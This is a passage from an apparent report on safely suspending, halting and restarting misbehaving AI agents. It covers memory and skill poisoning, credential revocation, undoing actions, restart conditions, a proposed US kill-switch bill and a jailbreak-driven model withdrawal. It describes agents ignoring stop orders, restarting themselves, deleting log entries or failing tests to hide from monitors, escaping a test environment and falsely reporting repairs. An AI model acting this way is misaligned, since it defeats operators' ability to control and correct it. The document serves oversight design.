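A sensible default is to move a suspended agent's cache to main memory during an automatic check that takes seconds, and to discard it when the agent has to wait for a person. Xia and colleagues' scheduler does something similar for agents waiting on tools. It keeps the busiest agents' caches in accelerator memory and the next busiest in main memory, and discards the rest. On real coding sessions under heavy load, it completed 64% more work than the best alternative.

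Safety is another reason to discard the cache. The keys and values for each token depend on all the text before it, so they go out of date if someone edits an earlier passage. *PatchKV* (2026) warns that a correctly stored cache can still be invalid for this reason. If a reviewer deletes a hostile web page from the transcript but keeps the old cache, the page can still influence the model. The runtime should rebuild the cache from the point of the edit onwards.

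### A copy to resume and a copy to investigate

A suspended agent's state needs to be saved in two copies, one to resume from and one that stays unchanged for investigators, because making the agent safe to resume may mean deleting what investigators want to see.

The copy for resuming contains the transcript, plans, memory, files and, if necessary, running processes. Reviewers may edit it, and the operator can delete it once the agent no longer needs it. The evidence copy contains the same material before any edits, plus the logs, the model version, the alarms and a list of the credentials the agent held. It should be read-only, with a checksum to reveal later changes, and no agent should load it. The law may also require a company to keep some of this material, including weights and telemetry.

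Evidence should come from records the agent couldn't alter, because its own files may be doctored, as some were in July 2026. Restoring an older checkpoint must not return the logs to an earlier state. In *Agent libOS* (2026), restoring an agent leaves its audit records and its record of effects on outside systems intact.

A snapshot of a running machine can contain passwords that were in memory. Access to either copy should therefore be at least as strict as access to the agent was. Suspending the credentials in step 3 limits the damage if a copy leaks.

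### When a faithful copy restores the fault

An agent's saved state may contain the cause of its misbehaviour. If an agent was stuck in a loop, an exact copy will probably start looping again, and any false instruction the agent had accepted will still be accepted in the copy. Processors differ in this respect because their saved data usually has nothing to do with why they overheated.

Deleting the instruction may not be enough, because agents increasingly turn experience into memories, summaries and reusable procedures called skills. Suppose a customer tells a support agent that refunds under $200 no longer need approval, and the agent saves this as a memory. It later condenses its memories into a summary and writes a refund skill based on that summary. A second agent then copies the skill. If the operator deletes only the original memory, the summary and both copies of the skill remain.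 Chen and colleagues call such derived material "descendants".

The survey cites SkillJack, a study of attacks through skills, in which 80.0% of the attacks persisted after the original poisoned records were gone. These attacks were designed to spread into skills, so an ordinary mistake may be easier to remove. But faults can outlive a session even without an attacker. In SkillMisevo-Bench, another test the survey covers, all 21 set-ups in which agents developed their own skills produced unsafe ones, and 15 still caused harm in a fresh session. A new conversation that keeps the old skill library can therefore carry over earlier faults.

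Chen and colleagues advise isolating suspect material and tracing what derives from it before deleting anything, because deletion can destroy the trail. The operator can search the places where Dehghantanha and Homayoun say a compromise can persist: the session, the search index, the workspace, access tokens, memory, other agents and the channels that deliver software updates. The operator should record any of these that nobody could inspect. After the repair, the operator should test the agent on the kind of task that triggered the fault, and test it again once it has begun learning new things.

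Repairing the material derived from a bad memory is demanding, and there is little evidence on how well it works. Most of the defences in the survey stop a bad memory from being saved or a bad action from going ahead, and few make such repairs. One exception, SafeEvolve, withdraws skills that have led to harm, and agents no longer retrieved those skills in its tests. The tests didn't establish whether other material derived from the skills was also gone.

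Resuming from an older checkpoint, saved before the contamination, avoids much of this work. But the operator has to know when the contamination began, and loses any useful work the agent has done since the checkpoint. Resuming this way also doesn't undo completed actions or remove the original cause, so an agent facing the same impossible task or hostile message may go wrong again, as agents did after OpenAI's restart in July 2026.

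### What expires during a pause

Locks often expire so that a crashed program can't block others forever. Suppose an agent locks a customer's record, reads it and is then suspended for an hour. The lock expires, and an employee corrects the customer's address. When the agent resumes, it assumes it still has the lock and overwrites the correction. Databases can prevent this by numbering each lock and refusing changes with an old number. If the database doesn't do this, the runtime should obtain a new lock and have the agent read the record again.

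An agent's login may expire while it is suspended, and the new session may not keep the old one's settings. If the agent was working in a test database and the new session opens the live one by default, its next command will run on the live database. The runtime should check which account, folder or database the session is connected to before allowing any action.

Facts in the transcript go out of date without any error message. Wu and colleagues describe an agent that saves a list of current employees who may receive confidential documents. If one leaves the company during the pause, the resumed agent sends the documents to a former employee. The team also found 1,357 references in saved agent state whose meaning depended on circumstances outside that state, including 222 uses of "now" and 178 of "current state". A checkpoint should record the actual time, price or file version.

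An approval can become outdated while an agent is suspended. Suppose a manager approves an order for 1,000 parts at $20 each, and the price rises to $26 during the suspension. If the saved state records only "order approved", the agent will spend $26,000 instead of $20,000 when it resumes. Chen and colleagues describe a method that attaches conditions and a fixed ceiling to each approval. The agent's authority can shrink when circumstances change, but it can never exceed the ceiling. Nobody has measured how often approvals become outdated, so operators have to choose the conditions by judgement. Agent libOS checks permissions again when it starts a new agent from a checkpoint, and drops any that have expired or been revoked.

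An approval can also take effect more than once. Khan had several processes resume the same saved approval at once, and nearly all of them carried out the approved action. In 36 of 40 test conditions, all of them did. Two engineers who both press "resume" could therefore send the same payment twice. Khan's remedy is to have each process try to claim the approval in a shared record before acting, which only one can do.

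The longer a suspension lasts, the more there is to check before the agent can safely continue. The operator should set a time limit when the suspension begins, based on how quickly the agent's information goes out of date. The limit might be a few minutes for a trading agent and several weeks for one tidying an archive. After that, it is usually easier to halt the agent and give the unfinished work to a new one.

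## Halting a system and deciding when it may restart

"Halt" can mean at least four things, and each leaves something running.

| Kind of halt | What it stops | What may continue |
|---|---|---|
| Ending one agent's process | The program that runs the agent | Sub-agents, scheduled jobs, and requests that other services have accepted |
| Revoking its credentials | New requests made with those credentials | Credentials derived from them, work already accepted, and programs that need no login |
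| Stopping all inference of a model | Every agent that runs on the model, the next time it needs output | Programs those agents started, and copies of the model on other companies' computers |
| Withdrawing a model version | New sessions with that version | Sessions already open, and other versions with the same fault |

Ending a process or revoking credentials affects one agent, so it suits a fault in that agent's task, memory or access. Stopping inference or withdrawing a version disrupts everyone who uses the model, but this is justified when the fault is in the model itself, as OpenAI decided on 25 July 2026.

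Revoking an agent's credentials may not be enough. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) distinguishes ending an agent's session from removing its identity. An agent that loses only its session may still be registered, and other systems may still trust it. To remove the identity, the operator deletes it from the central directory and signals all connected systems to remove it from their access lists.

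### Stopping effects before processes

An operator who halts an agent should work in this order.

1. Block its effects. The runtime refuses new actions, and outside services refuse requests made under the agent's authority.
2. Revoke the credentials of the agent and its sub-agents.
3. Save the evidence copy, then end the processes. Any software that restarts crashed agents goes first, followed by the agent, its sub-agents and its scheduled jobs.
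4. Account for everything the agent had started, and mark each item as finished, cancelled or unknown.

If the operator ends the agent's process before blocking its effects, its sub-agents keep working with valid credentials, and restart software may bring the agent back. Once the operator has blocked those effects, anything still running can waste computing time but can't move money or delete records.

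*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that stopping an agent may require action on each of its sub-agents. It proposes a design in which revoking one credential also invalidates all those derived from it, which is much faster than finding a hundred sub-agents individually. A halt can revoke credentials earlier than a suspension does if the operator has a separate read-only login for checking with outside services what happened to actions still in progress.

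The usual signs that an agent has stopped can all be misleading. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a controller that receives confirmation of a cancellation, revokes the agent's token and detects that its process has exited. But a queue has already accepted a message from the agent, and a remote worker can still act on it.

The proposed remedy starts by retiring the authority the agent was working under, so that nobody can issue new credentials from it. Each outside service then installs a "fence" that blocks any request that depends on the retired authority. Finally, a coordinator accounts for every remaining task, message and credential. If evidence is missing, the result is "indeterminate", and a timeout never counts as success.

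Zhu and Wang tested this without real outside services. An action scheduled before the halt still went through in the two runs that only cancelled the task and the one that only retired the authority. It did not go through in the two runs that added the fence. The method can't certify a halt if a service offers no fence, no expiry and no way to check the outcome.

A sub-agent may also be working for somebody else. Zhu and Wang let it continue if it has separate, valid authority for that work and explicitly switches to that authority. Without this exception, halting one customer's agent could stop a shared service for everyone.

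The timing of the fence matters because some services check authority only when they accept a request. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* that withdrawing the authority later doesn't invalidate a request such a service has already accepted. To stop a late payment, the payment service has to check again just before it pays, or provide a way to cancel.

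A halt must not rely on the agent's cooperation, because an agent may not stop when told to if it has misunderstood its task, come under someone else's control or begun to evade its operators.

The agent's framework can't be relied on to enforce a halt either. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested the approval, cancellation and timeout controls of six widely used frameworks, and none fully prevented further effects. Some tools completed their action after the framework had reported the run as cancelled or timed out. Khan's solution is to make every action pass through a separate program, which blocked every violation found in the tests and added about a millisecond to each write. The program can't block an action that reaches the outside world by another route.

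### Making the cutoff independent

Intel's cutoff works whether or not the throttle is enabled. In a datasheet for a later Pentium, Intel says the cutoff acts after a catastrophic cooling failure, whatever the processor is doing. In another datasheet, Intel says software can't read the cutoff temperature.

MI9 terminates an agent only for critical violations, and only after milder containment has failed. Wang and colleagues argue that an abrupt shutdown can corrupt the agent's state or trigger unexpected recovery behaviour.

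Terminating an agent only after isolation has failed prevents some needless halts. MI9 can isolate an agent at once, and an agent that receives only simulated results has no outside effects, which limits the risk of delaying termination. But one controller has to order the isolation, notice that it has failed and then order the termination. If the controller crashes, or the agent takes control of it, the termination may never come. Intel's cutoff, by contrast, needs only a high enough temperature. A chip that overheats gradually still reaches the throttling temperature first, so making the cutoff independent doesn't remove the milder stage.

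The 2001 heat-sink test by Tom's Hardware shows why the cutoff matters so much, especially through a fourth chip, the Athlon MP.

| Processor | Protection | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Intel Pentium 4, 2 GHz | Throttle and cutoff | Slowed down but kept running, with no data lost |
| Intel Pentium III, 1 GHz | Cutoff only | Hung after a few seconds, but worked again after a reboot |
| AMD Athlon MP, 1.2 GHz | A temperature sensor that the motherboard had to read | Crashed in a split second and burned out at almost 300 °C |
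| AMD Athlon 1.4 GHz | None | Burned out in less than a second, reaching 370 °C |

Siemens had assured Tom's Hardware that the protective circuit on its motherboard worked, but the circuit failed to protect the Athlon MP when the heat sink was removed. Siemens' engineers explained after the test that the sensor could follow a temperature rise of only 1 °C per second. That may be fast enough for a failed fan, but not for a missing heat sink. The Pentium III had no throttle but survived because its cutoff was fast enough.

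Tom's Hardware tested only one chip of each type, but AMD responded a few weeks later with a circuit that cuts the power above about 85 °C, according to the site's article *Barton's Here*. Another of its articles, *What if Your CPU Cooler Fails?*, reports that some later AMD processors shut down the whole computer without throttling themselves first. Someone who can build only one stage for an agent should likewise build the cutoff, and add the slow stage later to save work.

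An independent cutoff for an agent needs its own signal and way to act. For example, a bank can enforce a spending cap even if the agent's runtime has failed. Nvidia's Sentry hardware design monitors agents from outside the computer they run on. *Law at the Speed of AI* cites Nvidia as saying that Sentry can quarantine an agent within milliseconds of an attempted escape.

Credentials that expire quickly are a simpler option. Suppose an agent's credentials last five minutes and only the monitoring system can renew them. (Figures in this section's examples are invented unless a source is named.) If the monitoring system fails, the agent loses access within five minutes without anyone sending a stop command. But a fault in the renewal service would halt every agent that depends on it.

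Intel processors also have a warning stage between throttling and the cutoff. If the temperature stays high after throttling starts, the processor sets a sticky bit and raises an interrupt so that the computer can shut down in an orderly way. When milder measures fail, an agent's runtime could likewise close open transactions before it ends the agent. This keeps the useful part of MI9's rule. The abrupt cutoff should still trigger automatically whenever the agent crosses a hard limit, such as exceeding a spending cap or trying to disable its monitor.

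### What a halt can break

An abrupt halt can leave work half done, as when forced resets damaged files on a Pentium 4 computer. An agent might have charged a customer without sending the order, or moved only half the records to a new database. The old and new databases then hold different records, and other programs may use either one.

Processes can also keep running after the agent that started them has stopped. For example, a test server may keep costing money, or a nightly job may keep emailing customers. Zhu and Wang's list of things to look for includes timers, queued messages, reservations, saved retries and webhooks (addresses that other services call when something happens). These are hard to tell apart from legitimate work if nobody has recorded who started them.

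Other services may depend on the halted agent. If an online shop uses it to check addresses, orders pile up when it stops responding, and the shop's software may keep resending the same requests. The runtime should return a clear message that the agent has been halted, so that those services can switch to a replacement or hold their requests.

### Undoing a half-finished purchase

A compensating transaction is a new action that counteracts an earlier one, such as a refund after a payment. The "saga" pattern, long used in databases, divides a long transaction into steps and pairs each step with an action that compensates for it.

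Suppose an agent is booking a flight, a hotel and a car, and the operator halts it after the hotel.

| Step | What the log contains | Compensating transaction | Money returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book a flight for $400 | Completed, with a booking reference | Cancel the flight | $350, after a $50 fee |
| Book a hotel for $300 | Completed, with a booking reference | Cancel the hotel | $300 |
| Book a car for $150 | Nothing | None | None |

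The recovery software works backwards, cancelling the hotel and then the flight, which leaves the traveller with no bookings and $50 less. The order matters when a later step depends on an earlier one. For example, if an agent has opened an account and paid money into it, the money has to come out before the account closes.

Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, use a similar trip to explain software that does this automatically. RAC logs every tool call before it starts and when it ends. To undo the work, it reconstructs the sequence of calls from the log, reverses it and looks up the tool that counteracts each call. It takes the details it needs, such as a booking reference, from the logged results.

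On two sets of test tasks, RAC was at least 1.5 times better in speed and token use than recovery methods that use a language model to plan, and sometimes eight times better. Those tests involved failed tools and other disruptions, not agents halted for misbehaviour, so RAC needs two changes for use after a halt. It normally retries a failed action and looks for alternatives before undoing anything, and the operator of a halted agent should skip both steps. If RAC can't find a compensating tool, it treats the original call as having had no side effects. After a halt, the software should pass such calls to a person instead.

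The recovery software also needs its own credentials, since the halt has revoked the agent's. These should allow it to cancel and refund but not to buy.

Compensation doesn't erase what happened. Tallam points out that nobody can unsend an email, and that undoing one agent's work may require coordination with other agents when their actions are interleaved. A compensating transaction can also fail, or end without a clear result.

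If the log listed the car booking as started but not completed, its outcome would be unknown. A search that found no booking wouldn't rule one out while the original request could still arrive. Zhu and colleagues therefore allow a retry only when it can't create a second booking under any outcome that fits the evidence.

They also tested how well language models finish interrupted tasks. Two models safely completed 30 of 58 simulated tasks when a planning program recommended each next step, and 9 when they had only the evidence. In a separate test without language models, three simpler methods did as well as the planner. Ordinary software is probably a better choice than a language model for deciding what to undo.

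Few agent systems have a way to undo changes. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of the 435 works it covered.

Undoing everything isn't always best. The traveller may still want the trip, and an employee can finish the arrangements by booking a car for $150. Someone should decide whether to finish or cancel the trip before the recovery software starts cancelling, unless the earlier bookings are part of the misbehaviour.

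### Falling back to an earlier version

When an operator withdraws a model version, an earlier one can often take over. The operator has to install it and test it with the current tools beforehand, because a tool may have changed since that version last used it. Going back also helps only if the earlier version doesn't have the same fault, and two versions from the same training run may share it.

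The earlier version should start from a clean state, or it may pick up the fault from the newer version's memories and skills. It should also receive new credentials. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists a change of model among the events that should trigger revocation.

Automatic fallback can defeat a halt. Suppose a runtime switches to another model whenever the usual one stops responding. If the operator stops the usual model because a hostile message has hijacked an agent, the agent continues on the other model with the same transcript and credentials. The runtime therefore has to distinguish a deliberate halt from an outage and leave the agent stopped after a halt.

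### Learning from an incident automatically

*AIR* (Xiao, Sun and Chen, 2026) tested software that detects an incident, contains it, repairs the damage and writes a rule to stop it happening again. A developer first describes possible incidents in ordinary language. Each description specifies which tool triggers a check, what counts as an incident and how to repair the damage.

In one example, a coding agent copies a sensitive system file into an unprotected folder. AIR has the agent compare the result with the description, delete the copy and look for other exposed files. AIR then ends the task. It also has the agent write a rule that blocks later plans to copy system files into users' folders.

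Xiao and colleagues tried AIR on three kinds of agent, all running on OpenAI's GPT-5. The table shows their results, summed across incident types.

| Agent | Incidents | Detected | Repaired | Given an effective preventive rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 567 | 542 | 122 of 122 classed as repairable | 535 |
| Simulated household robot | 143 | 143 | 134 | 138 |
| Web browser | 47 | 44 | 43 | 43 |

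The perfect repair rate for coding agents covers only about a fifth of their incidents. Xiao and colleagues treated the other 445 as beyond repair, including those in which the agent had deleted sensitive files or posted them online. AIR checks for incidents only after an action is complete, so it can't replace a gate that blocks dangerous actions beforehand.

The preventive rules worked well on repeated tasks. Over three runs of the same 100 coding tasks, incidents fell from 54 to 6 and then to none. Because the tasks didn't change, this is weaker evidence that the rules would prevent new kinds of incident.

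AIR raised no false alarms in 85 safe tasks, but that sample is too small to rule out a false-alarm rate of 3.5%. At that rate, an operator running 10,000 sessions a day would halt 350 of them needlessly. AIR also made safe tasks take at least 40% longer.

The browser agent succeeded 98% of the time when it had written repair instructions and 77% of the time when it had to work out the repair itself. Operators should therefore write the recovery steps before an incident. A person should check any steps that a language model drafts, because some of those in the study were impossible, such as restoring a deleted file.

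AIR's main weakness as a response to misbehaviour is that the agent judges its own actions and repairs its own damage. The coding agents in the tests were following risky instructions and had no evident reason to hide the result, but a deceptive agent could report that nothing was wrong. AIR is better suited to accidents, and even then something other than the agent should confirm the repair.

### Conditions for a restart

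A halted system should stay down until it meets five conditions.

| Condition | What the person approving the restart should see |
|---|---|
| The cause is known | A test that reproduces the fault, and one in which removing the cause makes it disappear |
| The state is clean or gone | A list of what the team kept, what it deleted and what it couldn't inspect |
| The credentials are new | Proof that outside services reject the old ones |
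| Permissions start out reduced | A list of what the agent may do, and when it will get the rest back |
| A named person approves | A dated record of the decision and the reasons for it |

Finding the cause takes the longest, and operators may be tempted to restart without finding it, as OpenAI did on 7 July 2026. If investigators can't find the cause, they can still restart the agent with so little access that a repeat would be harmless. If its access can't be limited that far, a replacement should do the work.

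Discarding the agent's state is the safer default, because cleaning it depends on finding every copy of the fault. The new agent can receive a short description of the unfinished work, which should be written by a person or, if the old agent wrote it, checked against outside records first.

Old approvals are as dangerous after a restart as after a suspension. *Always-On Agents* warns that a restart can revive permissions the agent has already used up. Nvidia's OpenShell, software for running agents in isolated environments, issues new credentials whenever an environment restarts, which invalidates the old ones.

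A restart is a convenient time to catch changes that nobody reviewed, so the operator should also compare the agent's tools with those it had when someone last approved it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* recommends a new approval whenever an agent gains a tool, a tool's interface changes or the agent delegates work to a sub-agent.

The agent can regain its permissions as evidence accumulates that the fault is gone. If the fault used to appear in one session out of 200 and still did, there would be only about a 5% chance of 600 sessions without it. The operator might therefore allow only drafts for the first 600 sessions, then small payments, then larger ones. Clean sessions are much weaker evidence if the fault appears only when the agent can make payments, or if the agent may be behaving well because it knows it is on probation. The sessions should therefore include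 tasks like the one that caused the halt, and the operator should require approval for the first payments.

One named person should approve the restart, since members of a team may each assume that somebody else checked. If a condition hasn't been met, that person should record which one and why they accepted the risk. The runtime should not start the agent without a record of this approval, even after a power cut or a software update restarts everything else.

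## Who may order each stage, and what US law would require

Whether software or a person should order a stage depends on how much harm a mistaken order does and how much harm a late one does. The runtime can therefore slow an agent without asking anyone, but a person should normally decide whether to stop a model for every customer. For a company that runs many agents, a sensible division would be:

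| Stage | Who may start it | Who may end it |
|---|---|---|
| Slow or narrow one agent | The runtime, the agent's user or anyone on call | The runtime if the problem was compute use, otherwise a reviewer |
| Suspend one agent | The runtime at the second threshold or after a missed deadline, or anyone on call | A reviewer from outside the team that wants the agent's work |
| Halt one agent | The runtime at a hard limit, otherwise the person leading the response | The named person who approves restarts |
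| Stop a model for everyone | A senior manager on duty, or a deputy if the manager doesn't answer within minutes | The same manager, with the security team's agreement |

More people should be able to start a stage than to end it. Suppose, in an invented example, that three engineers independently judge the same alarm, and each has a 70% chance of recognising a real problem. They catch the problem 97% of the time if any one of them may suspend the agent, but only 34% of the time if all three have to agree. Letting any one of them act also causes more false stops. If each engineer would wrongly suspend a harmless agent 5% of the time, at least one of the three would do so 14% of the time.

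The same arithmetic is a reason to let fewer people restart an agent. If each of three engineers has a 10% chance of mistaking a faulty agent for a safe one, and any of them may restart it, the faulty agent comes back 27% of the time. With a single named approver, it comes back 10% of the time. Requiring a second approver would cut that to 1% if their mistakes were independent, but two people who read the same incident summary tend to make the same mistake.

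People also have to be willing to use the power to stop. An engineer who must justify a suspension in advance, or who is blamed for one that proves unnecessary, will wait for more evidence. It is better to let the order take effect and review it afterwards.

The same asymmetry suits an agent's thresholds. Staff could tighten them on their own authority but would need approval to loosen them, much as computer makers can lower a processor's throttling temperature but not raise it.

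### What the AI Kill Switch Act would require

The company that runs an agent often isn't the one that runs its model. A shop can freeze its customer-service agent and revoke the agent's credentials, but only the model's provider can stop the model. According to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), nothing currently requires the developers of the most powerful models to keep a working ability to intervene.

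The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would create such a duty. Lieu, a California Democrat, and Rep. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it on 23 July, two days after OpenAI named its own models as the Hugging Face intruders. But the bill was drafted before that news. Virtualization Review (2026) notes that the draft is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion.

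The bill covers AI systems whose development used computing power worth more than $100 million at US cloud prices. A company has duties under it if it meets three tests:

- It runs such a system, or a product that incorporates one.
- It offers the system to others through a hosted service or something similar.
- It earned at least $500 million from the system, together with its affiliates, in the previous calendar year.

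Companies that offer a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt.

The revenue test may leave out new models. Anthropic's Fable 5 came out in June 2026, so it earned nothing in 2025, and if each model counts as a separate system, Anthropic would have had no duties for Fable 5 in its first year. The Secretary of Homeland Security could fix this, because the bill requires the Secretary to update both definitions by rule within 90 days and every year after. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency would do the work, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

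The bill would require covered companies to be able to stop a system's inference, cut off users' access to it, suspend access for a particular account, user or pattern of use that poses a risk, and shut the system down. The bill doesn't explain how shutting a system down differs from stopping its inference. Suspending an account comes closest to suspending a single agent, although programs the agent has started may keep running.

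When writing these rules, the Secretary must also consider requiring a graduated set of measures, for use when there is evidence of a credible risk of an incident:

1. Throttle the system's inference rate, its users' access or its computing power.
2. Disable or restrict one of its capabilities.
3. Suspend it.
4. Shut it down.
5. Move operations that depend on it to a backup or an earlier version.

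The Secretary could consider this list and then decide against requiring it. The bill itself therefore doesn't require companies to be able to throttle their systems, although Lieu's office and Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) both present throttling as a requirement. The gap would matter in an emergency. The Secretary may order any "proportionate" action, which could well include a slowdown, but a company that had never built a throttle couldn't slow its whole system. It could only suspend individual accounts or shut the system down, much as a Pentium III had a cutoff but no throttle.

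### When the government could give an order

The Secretary could issue an emergency order after determining that one of the bill's four kinds of "covered incident" had occurred. The examples here are invented.

| Incident | Example | Must it cause harm? |
|---|---|---|
| Interfering with a lawful instruction to shut down | An agent restarts itself after its operator stops it | No |
| Unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million in economic damage | An agent disables the computers of several hospitals | Yes |
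| Hiding a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism | An agent deletes entries from its own log | No |
| Loss of control, meaning that the system pursues a goal its developer or operator didn't intend | An agent gains access to its own model's weights without permission | No |

Some accounts of the bill give a different trigger for emergency orders. Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* ties orders to catastrophic harm, which only one of the four kinds of incident involves. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that supports the bill, describes the government acting on a "credible risk" of catastrophe. Under the bill's text, a credible risk would trigger the company's graduated measures, if the Secretary requires them, but the Secretary could issue an emergency order only after an incident.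 The Secretary could do so even if the company had already contained the problem.

The definitions of concealment and loss of control are very broad. A coding agent that deletes a failing test and hides this from its monitor arguably meets both, and the company would have to report it within 15 days of finding out. If a company ran 10 million agent sessions a day and this happened in one in 100,000, it would have 100 incidents to report every day.

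An emergency order would work as follows.

1. The Secretary consults the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, then orders action proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident.
2. The company carries out the order, preserves the system's weights and telemetry, tells operators and users where practicable, and confirms that it has complied.
3. The Secretary checks compliance, for example by inspecting the site, and reports to Congress.
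4. The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider. The order stays in force meanwhile, and if the Secretary hasn't answered within five days, the request fails.
5. The company has 60 days from the order to ask the federal appeals court in Washington to review it.

A company could face penalties of up to $2 million a day for breaking the rules and up to $20 million a day for breaking the provisions on emergency orders. The Washington Examiner's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled after hack by rogue model* gives the higher figure as a penalty per violation. At $20 million a day, a company that only just met the revenue test would owe a year's income from the system after 25 days. The Secretary would have to offer a hearing before imposing a penalty, and a trivial violation wouldn't count if the company corrected it within 30 days.

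The bill doesn't say how an order ends. A company that finds and repairs the fault in the third week has missed the deadline for reconsideration and has no list of conditions to meet before restarting. The Secretary could solve this by writing those conditions into the order.

The duty to preserve evidence is also narrower than investigators would want. It covers weights and telemetry, which might include transcripts, though the bill doesn't define the term. It doesn't mention agents' working state, such as their memory files, running processes and unfinished actions. Much of this state is on customers' computers, and a customer who hears that the model is going offline might delete the agent. The duty also begins only with an order, and the company may have deleted evidence by then.

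Incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing" don't count. This is reasonable because testers provoke misbehaviour on purpose and would otherwise have to report every successful test. But the Hugging Face breach began in a test. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes this exclusion, and that the bill covers systems offered to third parties, whereas the breach involved a model that OpenAI hadn't released. The Secretary could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and that the environment was no longer controlled once the agents got out. "Other structured testing" has no such definition, so a court might disagree. It would be safer to exclude only misbehaviour that stays inside the test environment.

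### The arguments over the bill

Supporters of the bill mainly cite public safety. In the statement from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI says no law guarantees that companies can shut down a system that has gone out of control. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network compares the bill to a car's brakes, which let people drive faster. The office also cites an AI Policy Institute poll in which 86% of voters supported a guaranteed ability to shut these systems down.

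Providers of hosted models can already stop them, as Anthropic showed in June 2026 by withdrawing two models within hours. It is less clear that providers can always act quickly. On 19 July, OpenAI took more than five hours after an alert to begin stopping its runs. The bill sets no time limit for stopping a model, and the Secretary's rules could usefully add one.

Opponents fear government overreach. Charles (2026), in *Skynet Panic or Power Grab?*, an article for the conservative site Townhall, objects in the headline that the government could shut down AI "on a whim". Having to find that an incident has occurred, consult two other officials, report to Congress and answer to a court would make it harder to act on a whim. But "loss of control" is so broad that an incident would be easy to find, and a company could be offline for weeks before any judge looked at the evidence. An order that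 expired after, for example, two weeks unless the Secretary renewed it with published reasons would address much of this objection without delaying the first response.

An order could also hurt businesses that have done nothing wrong. Ofonagoro warns in *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* that taking a model offline by government order could disrupt customers' businesses unless they have another model ready. The bill addresses this problem only in part. The Secretary must consider disruption to critical infrastructure when writing the rules, but an emergency order need only be proportionate to the incident, not to the damage the order itself would do. Users may also not learn of the order until the service stops.

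The last objection is that a kill switch can't recall weights that are already public. Khawam (2026) writes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of weights once they publish them. An order could still stop a large company from hosting an open-weight model, but it couldn't stop someone from running a private copy. Rep. Ted Lieu, as quoted by his office, bases the case for urgency on closed-weight models, which developers keep on computers they control. The objection has little force for those models unless someone steals the weights.

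In late November 2026 the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast. House Democrats had just elected Lieu as their caucus chair, and he wanted Congress to pass the bill before its term ended in early January. If it doesn't, the sponsors will have to reintroduce the bill.

### The June 2026 withdrawal

The government has already halted a model without the bill. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of one model: Fable 5, for general use, and Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners working on cyber defence. Three days later, the company received a letter from the Commerce Department ordering it to cut off access for every foreign national, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. It complained in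 its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the security concern.

The concern was a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The government and Anthropic disagreed about how serious this was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports the government's position as described by David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, who said that the jailbreak could help make a cyberweapon work and that Anthropic had refused a request to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every other model the company tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the same exploit. Anthropic had an interest in that result,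 but other researchers can check it.

Rozenshtein thinks Commerce probably relied on its power to require an export licence by letter, with immediate effect and no public consultation. It had earlier used this power to block sales of advanced chips to China. Commerce's action was the first enforcement of export controls on access to an AI model, and Rozenshtein doubts that using a model remotely counts as exporting it.

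The order gave Anthropic no option milder than cutting people off, but the models came back in stages. On 26 June the government approved access to Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations. The Commerce Secretary wrote that "appropriate safeguards" were in place for these trusted partners, according to a letter quoted by Tech Policy Press. Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after the order. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, calls the result a fragile truce.

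Fable 5 came back with a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. Blocked requests go to an earlier model, Opus 4.8. This combines two measures from the bill's graduated list, restricting a capability and falling back to an earlier version. Anthropic needed time to train the classifier, but it might have started on 12 June by sending anything related to cybersecurity to Opus 4.8. That would have annoyed many programmers, and disguised requests might still have got through, but most of Fable 5's users would have kept their service. If Sacks is right that the government first asked for a fix, the government did try a milder step, although such a request is easy to dispute without an agreed measure of severity.

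Anthropic is drafting a measure of jailbreak severity with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a jailbreak on how much capability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps, how easily someone could turn it into an attack and how easy it is to find. Based on Anthropic's evidence, the June jailbreak would score low on added capability. A government could use the scores to choose a stage, much as an operator uses a monitor's suspicion score, but so far the proposal specifies a response only for the most severe class of jailbreak.

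The AI Kill Switch Act would have given Anthropic a faster route to an answer. It could have asked for reconsideration by 14 June and had a decision by 19 June, with silence counting as a refusal. But a user tricking a model into helping isn't clearly any of the four kinds of incident, so the Secretary of Homeland Security might not have been able to act. The bill also doesn't limit export controls, so Commerce could still have sent the same letter. Lieu's office says the bill addresses the problems behind both the Fable 5 withdrawal and the Hugging Face breach, but read literally, it might not have applied to either.

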